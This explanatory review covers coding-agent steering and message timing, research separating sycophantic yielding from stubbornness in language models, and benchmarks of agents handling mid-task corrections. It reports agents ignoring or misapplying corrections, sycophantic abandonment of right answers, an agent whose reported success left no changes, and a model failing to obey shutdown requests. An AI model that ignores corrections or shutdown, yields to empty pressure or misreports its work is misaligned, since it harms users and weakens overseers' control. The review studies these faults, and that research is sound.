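A coding agent works in turns. A turn begins with a user's message and ends when the agent returns control to the user, which may be an hour and hundreds of commands later. The harness is the software between the user and the model that sends the model its input and runs the commands it writes. It also controls what happens to a message that arrives during a turn.

When a user sends a message while an agent is working, the tool can queue it until the turn ends or deliver it during the turn, which is called steering. GitHub, whose Copilot tools support both, gives "After this, also fix the tests" as an example of a message to queue and "Actually, don't create that file" as an example of one to steer with. The user can also stop the run. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops Claude in the middle of an action and keeps the conversation, so the user can redirect it.

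In Codex, pressing Enter steers the agent and pressing Tab queues a message (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI TUI Shortcuts and Slash Commands*). *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the introduction of steering to January 2026 and describes the wait-and-restart routine it replaced. That routine was tolerable for short jobs but wasteful when a user noticed that an agent deep in a complex job had taken a wrong turn three minutes earlier.

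Other products handle messages sent during a task differently. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has no separate queue and treats every such message as steering. Trigger.dev, a platform for running agents, holds each message until the current turn is complete by default, though developers can choose to have messages delivered between tool calls. Someone who types the same correction in both products will get a prompt response in Copilot but will have to wait for the turn to end in Trigger.dev under its default setting, even if both use the same model.

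Steering also has limits that users may not expect. According to *feat(app-server): turn/steer API* (Lin, 2026), a steering message in Codex can't change the model or the sandbox, the environment that limits what the agent can access. A user who regrets giving the agent access to the production database can tell it to stay away, but can't remove the access by steering.

### One message on its way to the model

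OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the documentation for GPT-6, is detailed enough to trace a message from the keyboard to the model. Suppose a user types "Keep the old table after all" while a company's migration agent, built on GPT-6, is working.

The company's application sends the message to OpenAI's server, which replies that it has accepted it, meaning only that the message is in a queue. The server lets the model finish the item it is writing and waits for any tool already running on OpenAI's side. If the model has called a tool on the company's own computers, the server also waits for the application to return the result. It then starts a new response that includes the user's message. Steering does not cancel tools that have already started or undo anything already done.

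Whether the old table survives can therefore depend on a few seconds:

| What the agent is doing when the message arrives | When the model sees the message | What happens to the old table |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a progress note | Usually once it has finished the note | The model can still keep it |
| Running the copying script | After the script ends and the application returns the result | The model can still keep it |
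| Waiting for approval to delete the table | After the application returns the user's decision | It survives if the user refuses |
| Writing the command that deletes the table | After the application has run the command | It is gone |
| Running that command | After the command ends | It is gone |

The fourth case is the most troubling, because the user objected before the deletion began. The model finishes writing the command, the application runs it, and the model then reads an instruction it can no longer follow. A developer could prevent this by having the application check for messages the model hasn't seen before it runs any irreversible command. If it finds any, it could hold the command back and tell the model.

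Undo functions may not help afterwards. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each prompt so that users can restore earlier versions of files, but Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, so a database table deleted by a command stays deleted. If the user rewinds, the restored code may try to read from a table that no longer exists.

The message may also never reach the model. Accepted messages exist only on the current connection, so OpenAI tells developers to keep their own record and not to assume a waiting message has survived a disconnection. The server can reject a message, for example if too many are already waiting. It reports the failure, but if the application ignores the report, the user is left believing the agent has received the correction.

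A fault in the harness can look like stubbornness in the agent. Cunningham describes one in *tui*, a change to the code of Codex. When a user pressed Enter while the agent was generating, a correction could be queued for the next turn, so the agent carried on without seeing it. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user of the Codex app reports that steering messages there also took effect only after the current turn had finished. The user came to like this as a way to line up work in stages, but a message meant to stop a deletion could arrive disastrously late.

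A developer can tell the two kinds of failure apart only by knowing when the user sent the message, when it entered the model's input and when the model wrote the command. Suppose the user sent the message at 14:02, the model wrote the deletion command at 14:03 and the message entered the model's input at 14:05. No model could have complied, so the fault lies in the software. If the message instead entered the input at 14:03 and the model wrote the command at 14:05, the model failed to follow an instruction it had already received. A test that checked only whether the table was deleted would count both cases as model failures.

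The delay matters most for stop orders. Vaughan suggests pressing Enter for urgent corrections such as "stop, don't delete that file", and says this interrupts the agent's work at once. Cunningham explains more exactly that the model receives such a message when the harness next calls it. A stop order should instead act on the harness directly, like the shutdown module Carey proposed.

### Sessions that mix talk and work

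Critics of this approach can point out that people mix conversation and autonomous work. A user may discuss table layouts for ten minutes, have the agent start the migration, and return halfway through with a question. If the prompt still contains the statement that nobody is watching, the model has false information just when someone is trying to correct it.

Instructions can depend on the message as well as the product. The Fable 5.1 prompt makes an exception when a user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud, in which case the model should report its findings and change nothing until the user asks for a fix. Developers can also update the instructions during a session. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how to add a system instruction at the point where it should start to apply, so an application could tell the model that the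 user has come back.

The model still has to recognize what the user is doing. Sometimes the software can supply this information, because a developer who starts an agent in a non-interactive mode knows that nobody will answer its questions. But users may also leave a window open without reading it. If the model wrongly assumes the user is absent, it may go ahead with a deletion without asking, and if it wrongly assumes the user is present, it may wait all night for a reply.

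The best answer to this difficulty is to make dangerous actions independent of the model's judgement. Anthropic points out that its payment prompt guides Claude but doesn't enforce anything, so it also tells developers to have a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. A company could require the same approval for any tool that deletes tables. Agents can also obey stop orders equally in every setting, even if they take more initiative in some than in others. However, approval requirements work only for actions the developer foresaw, and they wouldn't prevent an agent from spending the night on a layout the user had already questioned.

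A further objection is that a trait trained for one setting may appear in the other. Developers can use separate models, test each model in both settings, or correct the unwanted trait with a prompt. Prompts don't always work, however. When Anthropic told Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating, the model kept thinking at medium effort and above, and Anthropic advises developers to lower the effort setting instead. No comparable setting controls how readily a model gives way to an objection.

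## Is giving in too easily the opposite of stubbornness, or a separate fault?

A developer who trains a model to hold its ground needs to know whether it will also ignore more good corrections, as it would if giving in too easily were simply the opposite of stubbornness. That depends largely on whether the training changes the model's threshold or its judgement. The threshold is how convincing an objection has to seem before the model changes its answer, and judgement is its ability to tell good objections from bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, treats the two separately. Suppose a model scores each objection by how convincing it seems, and changes its answer whenever the score is above a threshold $t$. Bad objections score 0 on average and good ones score $d$, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

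| Judgement ($d$) | Threshold ($t$) | Gives in to bad objections | Accepts good objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 69% |

Training that raises the model's threshold for accepting objections makes it firmer but less responsive. Better judgement lets it accept more than twice as many good objections without giving in to any more bad ones. Training that improves judgement can therefore reduce both stubbornness and giving in too easily.

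### Too confident before criticism, too doubtful after it

Kumaran and colleagues found both faults in one model within a single exchange. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice from an invented second model and asked for a final answer. The researchers chose the second model's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it or was blank. The prompt for the final answer either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

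This experiment would be impossible with people, because they remember what they have just said. Gemma has no access to its first answer unless the prompt includes it, so the researchers could record that answer, measure Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, and then leave the answer out of the next prompt.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5 per cent of the time when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, those rates rose to 39.2 per cent with the answer shown and 85.0 per cent with it hidden. When the advice was blank and the answer was shown, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence averaged 21 percentage points too high. When the advice was blank and the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

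To find the cause, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the visible answer. They asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these planted errors but only 8.8 per cent of its own answers, so it was still using the question. In another version, they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. It changed 33.2 per cent of answers when they were visible and 31.3 per cent when they were hidden. Gemma apparently stuck to an answer only if it took the answer to be its own.

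It also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose Gemma is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, on average. An overreaction of that size would take it from 80 per cent to about 37 and make it switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Gemma even gave weight to an adviser who was right half the time, whose advice on a two-option question is worthless. It switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 77 per cent.

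A single scale from too firm to too pliable can't easily explain why a model would both overreact to disagreement and become surer on seeing its own answer. The two biases can also hide each other. When Gemma could see its answer and received opposing advice, its final confidence was only about 9 points too high, even though it still overreacted to the disagreement. GPT-4o showed both biases as well. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't test it for overreaction because they had no access to the necessary probabilities.

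Newer models show a similar split. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They replayed a question, an answer and one line from a user, then asked for the answer again. To subtract changes that happen anyway, they also ran a control replay without the user's line. On moral questions, models given a bare verdict as their own earlier answer were about half as likely to choose the opposite side as they would have been when answering afresh. Adding reasons to the verdict made them even less likely to switch. But when a user disagreed, the reasons reduced the effect of the user's line by only 3 percentage points on average.

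Huang and Zhang also found that giving in isn't a single trait. Some of their lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering another. A fairly confident opposing opinion increased GPT-5 mini's changes by 38 points, while a mild dispute added only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Across the models, a model's susceptibility to one kind of line was almost unrelated to its susceptibility to the other. Neither kind measurably moved Opus 5, but moral questions have no answer key, so this could be good judgement or stubbornness.

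*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that, in a study of 19 models, a Yes or No in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question, even though nobody had asked it to be consistent. An agent makes many related decisions in one session, so an early mistake could bias later ones before any user objects.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

To measure the two faults, researchers need to know whether the first answer was right as well as whether the model changed it.

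| | The model keeps its answer | The model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The first answer was right** | Justified firmness | Unsupported yielding, if the objection was empty or mistaken |
| **The first answer was wrong** | Stubbornness, if the objection contained good evidence | Rational updating, if the evidence leads it to the right answer |

Many tests count only the right answers a model abandons when challenged. Suppose researchers challenge a model's right answers without giving a reason and present good evidence against its wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it keeps and the share of wrong answers it corrects.

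| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Always changes | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Weighs the evidence | 7 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 87 | 85% |

A test that counted only abandoned answers would rank the model that never changes its answers first, ahead of a model that ends with 17 more right answers. A developer who used such a test to choose between training methods could end up selecting for stubbornness.

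*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses mainly on changes from right answers to wrong ones. This measures yielding, but a low rate could come from either good judgement or ignoring all corrections. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training on questions where the user prefers a wrong answer, then checking ordinary accuracy. A model could pass that check and still reject a user's correct suggestion.

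Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, counted how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed right answers and wrong ones when challenged without a reason. The model first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. After being told "I think that's wrong", it abandoned 71 of the 119 right answers and corrected only 12 of the 81 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from about 60 to 30 per cent.

Tran then had the user state an answer without saying that the model was wrong. The model corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70 per cent) when given the right answer, and abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers (65 per cent) when given a false one. It mostly adopted whatever answer the user gave, so the 57 corrections are poor evidence of rational updating. In the first table's terms, its $d$ was close to zero.

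A model that gives in easily can also be hard to correct. Asking for another answer corrected none of the 81 errors, a further request corrected one, and a fresh conversation corrected none. Across four models, a sentence retrieved from a document corrected 67 to 76 per cent of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12 per cent if it didn't. Users therefore can't rely on repeated doubt to get mistakes fixed, although keeping a wrong answer when nobody has supplied evidence isn't stubbornness.

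### Training for one skill or for both

An early attempt to teach both skills came from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. In their method, persuasion-balanced training, two models discuss a trivia question. One tries to persuade the other, whose prompt tells it either to accept or to resist. The software generates several replies at each turn, so the conversation branches into a tree. A reply $y$ gets a score of

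$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies $y'$ that directly follow it. For example, a reply that keeps the right answer and leads to two more right answers scores 3. If an alternative reply gives in and leads to only one right answer, it scores 1, and training teaches the model to prefer the reply that held firm. In other pairs, the better reply is the one that accepts a correction. The balanced version uses equal numbers of both.

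Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared it with training only to resist and training only to accept. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Right answers kept under persuasion | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1%, then 40.1% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2%, then 55.7% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9%, then 43.5% |
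| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2%, then 73.4% |

Training only to resist nearly eliminated the model's acceptance of corrections. A developer who measured only how far accuracy fell after the challenge would miss this, because by that measure it did almost as well as balanced training. Some training runs also produced a model that refused to answer, which explains its low accuracy before the challenge. The trade-off is clearer in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training only to resist raised the share of right answers it kept from 27 to 55 per cent, but cut the share of corrections it accepted from 59 to 19 per cent. Balanced training raised the first figure to 62 per cent and left the second at 60. On a third model, Mistral 7B, balanced training also improved resistance, but acceptance of corrections fell by about 6 points.

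With balanced training, it also mattered much less which model answered first when the 70B and 8B models discussed questions. Without this training, the pair did noticeably worse if the 70B model answered first, because it was then the first to come under the other's influence.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested how well several features of each exchange predicted a trained model's choices. They could predict about 96 per cent of the choices from just the probability the model gave its own answer and the probability it gave the alternative. Switching to the more plausible answer is sensible for trivia, but a model that did only this wouldn't change its answer when given good evidence against something it confidently believed. The scoring rule also rewards right answers even when the argument for them was weak, so the method doesn't directly teach a model to judge reasons.

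In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on four sets of questions. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it was wrong, it received a reference note with real evidence for the right answer. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones. Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1 per cent and corrected 53.7 per cent. If giving in too easily and stubbornness were opposite ends of one scale, Qwen's correction rate should have been lower than Llama's by much more than 7 percentage points, because Qwen was so much firmer when it was right.

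Training could still improve one skill while making the other worse. Training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced yielding on a fact-checking set by 32.9 points, but it also reduced the model's response to evidence by 53.7. Training it to accept evidence on maths problems increased corrections by 15.0 points, but also increased yielding by 11.7. On obscure trivia, however, training it only to resist pressure improved both skills, reducing yielding by 41.9 points and increasing corrections by 9.6.

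Joint training improved both skills in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues stress the seven failures, three of which involved Qwen3, the model that yielded least to begin with. Those failures show that training on both kinds of example isn't a dependable remedy. But the nine joint improvements could not have happened if the two faults were strictly opposite ends of one scale.

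The design has its own weakness, because the reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would get a perfect score for updating. The source did make some difference, since all four models corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. To measure judgement fully, researchers would also have to include false or irrelevant notes.

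### Room to reconsider

A model may need to work through a problem again before it can tell whether an objection is right. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions, had them answer immediately, and replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write up to either 96 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving a final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and ARC, a set of science questions.

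| Test | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

On ARC, a larger writing allowance more than doubled the number of corrections without increasing the number of abandoned answers. Better judgement should produce this pattern, and a lower threshold for changing answers couldn't have produced it alone.

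Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is its initial accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)c - ak$$

The challenge raises accuracy when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. With long replies on MMLU, that break-even point was about 76 per cent. Qwen3 4B started at 66 per cent, so its accuracy rose. A model that started at 90 per cent and reacted the same way would lose about 8 points, because it would have many more right answers to abandon. Better models therefore have to be more selective about changing their answers.

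The long replies may have helped partly because the models gave their first answers without any written reasoning, so the second turn was their first chance to work through the question. Lee always challenged the models, and a control without a challenge would show how much the reasoning achieved alone. The type of question probably matters too. Working through a science problem can expose a mistake, but it can't supply a trivia fact that the model never learned, which may be why Tran's empty challenges led to so few corrections. Huang and Zhang saw a similar contrast in arithmetic, where one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written work.

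Lee looked for a common cause in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Lee trained a simple classifier on them to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the same model would abandon. With short replies, the classifier improved on predictions based on the model's confidence alone, which suggests that a general readiness to change caused both kinds of change. It gave no such improvement with long replies.

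### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also alter a model's behaviour through activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to its activations as it answers. Lee steered Qwen3 4B towards keeping its answers, without allowing it any written reasoning. Abandoned right answers fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but corrections of wrong answers also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy didn't improve. The steering had raised the model's threshold for changing an answer without changing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

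Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a milder side effect in Llama 3 8B. Without steering, the model agreed with both "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, depending on what the user had said. Steering against agreement reduced this flattery by 89 per cent, but also reduced agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 per cent. The steering affected both kinds of agreement even though Buchan could distinguish them in the model's activations.

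Ma and colleagues reported more direct signs of a shared mechanism. Of the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding on one set of questions, between 32 and 45 were also among the 50 that most influenced updating. The average changes in activation behind the two behaviours pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. However, both measurements compare a model with and without a follow-up message, so some of the overlap may reflect only the presence of that message. Lee got a similarity of 0.785 with a related method, but withdrew the result after shuffled data gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. The overlap makes a shared mechanism plausible but doesn't show that the two behaviours are inseparable. When Ma and colleagues removed the common part of the two steering directions, the number of settings that improved updating without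 increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

A more selective method starts by working out which words in the prompt are pressure and which are information. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, use the same model to quote both kinds of text. While it answers, their software makes it pay less attention to the pressure and more to the information. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. If the pressure has a share $s$ of the attention and the software multiplies its weight by $\alpha$, the new share is

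$$\frac{\alpha s}{1 - (1-\alpha)s}$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.3$, a share of 40 per cent becomes about 17 per cent.

To test the method, they built CoPE-Bench, which presents each question in six versions. One is neutral, while others add a right or wrong claim from the user, or a passage that supports or contradicts the model's answer. The hardest version combines a wrong claim with a contradicting passage, and the two point to different answers. The model can then keep its original answer, follow the user or follow the passage, and its choice shows which fault it has, if any. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 9B.

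| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filtering the input | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Strengthening all context | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Suppressing pressure, amplifying information | 6.0% | 60.2% |

Filtering the input made the model firmer but less responsive, and strengthening all the context had the opposite effect. Only the method that treated the two kinds of text differently improved both firmness and responsiveness. When He and colleagues applied this method to randomly chosen words, the gap between the two rates shrank from 54 points to 12, so the method depended on which words were chosen. Suppressing pressure completely also made the model less accurate when the user's claim was right.

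The benchmark measures a narrow kind of responsiveness, though. Its contradicting passages are false by design, and a model that sticks to the true answer counts as stubborn, even though an agent that reads web pages shouldn't believe every passage it finds. The benchmark also doesn't cover changed instructions, which such a system might wrongly dismiss as pressure.

### Both faults in agent work

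Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, extended the comparison to coding and report writing, using five Gemini models. In reviews of finished code, a complaint that named no failing case lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. Prompts that told the models to stand firm raised their threshold for revising. On difficult exam questions, the models rejected more hints, both mistaken and valid, as these prompts became more insistent.

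Bui suggests instead that the agent write a private list of its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each before it reads the user's reply. In the database migration, the agent might be 95 per cent sure that no customers are missing, because it has compared the totals, but only 40 per cent sure that every key is unique, because it hasn't checked. "Are you sure?" gives it no reason to redo the comparison, but it should investigate the weaker claim if the user reports duplicate keys. If a complaint is too vague to match to a claim, the agent asks the user for a specific case.

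In one experiment, agents received mistaken complaints about 75 good drafts of reports and calculations, and valid corrections to 25 flawed ones. Without the list, they spoiled 54.7 per cent of the good drafts and fixed 24 of the flawed ones. When they wrote the list before reading the complaint, they spoiled 12.0 per cent and fixed 23. The list helped much less when they wrote it after reading the complaint, as they still spoiled 45.3 per cent. On exam questions with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints, the list raised balanced accuracy by about 6 to 7 points on the four models tested.

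The list may work partly through the bias that Kumaran and colleagues found, since it keeps the agent's earlier judgement in view. But it doesn't make the agent equally firm about everything. Bui also found that showing the agent the list wasn't enough without a rule for using it.

When coding work was unfinished, writing the list at every turn sometimes led smaller models to defend code they hadn't tested. Writing it only when the agent was less than 90 per cent confident in its work produced better results. When the feedback mixed mistaken complaints with real bug reports, this version raised the share of real bugs that Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed from 52 to 74 per cent, and its balanced accuracy from 73.5 to 83.7 per cent. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had less to gain. It spoiled none of its 15 good drafts without the list and one with it.

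### A test that would decide the question

The evidence suggests that giving in too easily and stubbornness are separate faults, but that crude methods of reducing one increase the other. A more decisive test would measure both faults in one model, before and after an intervention, in chat and in agent tasks. In each setting, researchers would give the model good and bad objections to work they already knew to be right or wrong.

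Suppose a model gives in to 30 per cent of bad objections and accepts 70 per cent of good ones. After training, it gives in to only 10 per cent of the bad ones. If training has only raised its threshold for accepting objections, the bell-curve calculation predicts that it will now accept about 41 per cent of the good ones. If it still accepts 70 per cent or more, its judgement has improved, and the two faults are separate enough for training to reduce both.

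The model would need room to reason before answering. Some trials should contain no objection, to show how often the model changes its mind without one. The bad objections should include false evidence as well as empty challenges; otherwise, a model would pass even if it believed every document it was shown. In agent tasks, researchers should judge the final files and databases, because an agent can reject a complaint and still rewrite working code.

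Bui's experiments come closest, since the same models faced valid and mistaken objections to both exam answers and code. But they changed the procedure around the model, not its training. Stengel-Eskin et al. and Ma et al. retrained their models but measured the results only in question answering and discussion. If a model trained by one of their methods got better at accepting valid objections and rejecting mistaken ones in chat, but ignored more bug reports as an agent, developers would know that better judgement in conversation doesn't guarantee better judgement in longer work.

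## Do agents take corrections in the middle of a task?

An agent can judge a correction to be right and still fail to change its work. Suppose the user writes "Keep the old table after all" at step forty of the database migration. The agent might fail to respond properly in four ways:

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Not noticing the correction | It carries on as before and deletes the table |
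| Acknowledging it without acting on it | It promises to keep the table, then runs the deletion it had planned |
| Acting on it badly | It keeps the old table but throws away the new ones |
| Forgetting it later | It keeps the table for an hour, then deletes it in a final clean-up |

A developer who checked only whether the old table survived would miss the discarded work and couldn't tell apart the other three failures, which need different remedies. A clearer alert might help an agent that overlooks messages, but not one that reads them, agrees and carries on anyway.

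*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, describes an agent that overlooked messages. The agent was handling purchase orders while other people wrote to it in a chat program. While it was busy with one request, a new message replaced one of its rules, and someone later corrected the budget and the supplier rules. The agent treated these messages as irrelevant and didn't update its task. An agent can also appear to ignore messages when the software delivers them late.

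### Changing a request partway through

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench to test how agents handle mid-task additions, revisions and retractions. It uses 165 web tasks on sites such as an online shop, a forum and a map. The researchers split each task into an opening request and a later message that the agent needed to get the right answer. The agent first worked from the opening request only, and they counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60 per cent of the way through and let the agent continue.

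The main result is a curve showing the share of tasks the agent had completed within a given number of actions after the message. After additions, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, had completed about 50 per cent within 10 actions and 55 per cent within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 38 per cent, and the three models from other developers between about 23 and 30 per cent. The curves flattened after about 10 actions, so allowing more actions would probably not have helped much.

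For comparison, Zou and colleagues graded runs in which the agent never received the message but still had to satisfy the final request. The table shows success rates for the best and worst models, calculated from their counts of successes and failures.

| Change | Opus 4.5 without the message | Opus 4.5 with it | Mistral Large 3 without the message | Mistral Large 3 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
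| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

An agent that ignored every message would do about equally well with or without them. Opus 4.5 almost never satisfied a revised request by luck, so it must have used the message in most of its successful runs. Retractions are less informative, because an agent that keeps following a restriction the user has withdrawn sometimes gets the right answer anyway.

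The failures are harder to interpret. Let $b$ be the success rate without the message and $s$ the rate with it. Suppose that the agent takes the message into account in a share $h$ of runs and succeeds in a share $f$ of those, and that in the other runs it does as well as it would without the message. Then

$$s = hf + (1-h)b \qquad\text{and so}\qquad h = \frac{s-b}{f-b}$$

For revisions, Opus 4.5 had $s$ = 54 per cent and $b$ = 2 per cent. If it always succeeded when it used the message, it must have used the message in 53 per cent of runs. But if the tasks were so hard that it succeeded only 60 per cent of the time when it used the message, it must have used it in about 90 per cent of runs. Zou and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents succeeded when given the complete request from the start, so a low score doesn't show that an agent was unwilling to change course.

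Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on coding tasks in *PersonaCodeBench*. A simulated user revealed extra requirements one by one, such as explaining a repair or providing a way to undo it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna completed the original task and met the extra requirements in 19 per cent of 100 tasks. The rate was 20 per cent when the user listed all the requirements in the first message, and 45 per cent when the researchers removed the extra requirements and their checks. The extra requirements therefore lowered the success rate far more than their late arrival did. However, this was a single run of one model, and requirements that add to a request may be easier to accept late than a revision that contradicts it.

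### Reading a correction and using it

Zou and colleagues describe a task in which an agent compares walking and driving times to a university. The user then adds that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the field and recalculates both routes before answering.

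When agents did use an added requirement, they usually built on their existing work. In tasks that Opus 4.5 completed both with and without the added message, it took about two fewer actions when it received the message. But in tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed either way, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens with the message than without it.

The effect of a message's timing varied by model. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 47 per cent when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57 per cent when it came four-fifths of the way through, while DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 30 to 24 per cent. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models have more trouble repairing work they have already done. However, their rates for Haiku 4.5 are identical to DeepSeek's at three of the four points on every website. That looks like a copying error, so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

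*DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, suggests that the type of correction matters. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 did best when the user gave concrete feedback on a piece of work, and worse when an interruption required them to replan. They did worst when they needed to ask for missing information, mostly because they committed to a guess too early. Each situation was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may again reflect task difficulty.

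An agent can also damage its work while satisfying a late request. In one *PersonaCodeBench* session, a shop owner wanted to be able to undo a change. The agent made the change and provided scripts to reverse it, and the simulated conversation ended well. But the agent had tested the reversal, and none of its changes remained in the project at the final check.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

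Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models in the middle of their written reasoning on maths and programming problems. They used three kinds of interruption:

- A hard interruption closes the reasoning and demands an answer.
- A soft interruption asks the model to hurry.
- An update changes the problem, for instance by correcting a number.

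After a hard interruption, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they sometimes continued reasoning in code comments. When asked to hurry on difficult problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 30 per cent.

Updates that arrived late in the reasoning reduced accuracy by up to 60 per cent. Unlike Zou and colleagues, these researchers knew how well each model did when it had the correct problem from the start, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the loss.

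They attribute about 80 per cent of the errors after updates to what they call self-doubt. In one example, the user corrected the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model quoted the correction but objected that it contradicted the original problem, apparently unsure whether to trust it. Doubt about the sender probably also explains much of Claude Fable 5's failure to obey unsigned shutdown requests.

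After each update, the researchers added a short passage in the model's own voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of maths questions and reduced it on harder maths and programming. But an attacker could write the same passage, so software should add it only after checking the update's source.

These experiments mainly used fairly small open models, because developers of closed models don't let outsiders insert text into their models' reasoning. The problems also didn't involve tools. A model that adapts well in the middle of a calculation might still leave an old value in a file or web form.

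### Corrections in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects nearly 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. They pushed back in 45.7 per cent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns.

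These figures measure how often users object, not how agents respond. Sessions with frequent objections can also go well. A language model graded the sessions for success and gave 87.5 per cent of them at least 50 out of 100. Half of the turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, so much of this pushback was closer to conversation than to interrupting a long plan. Users changed their goals in only about 5 to 8 per cent of sessions. The most common type of user kept the same goal but corrected the details closely.

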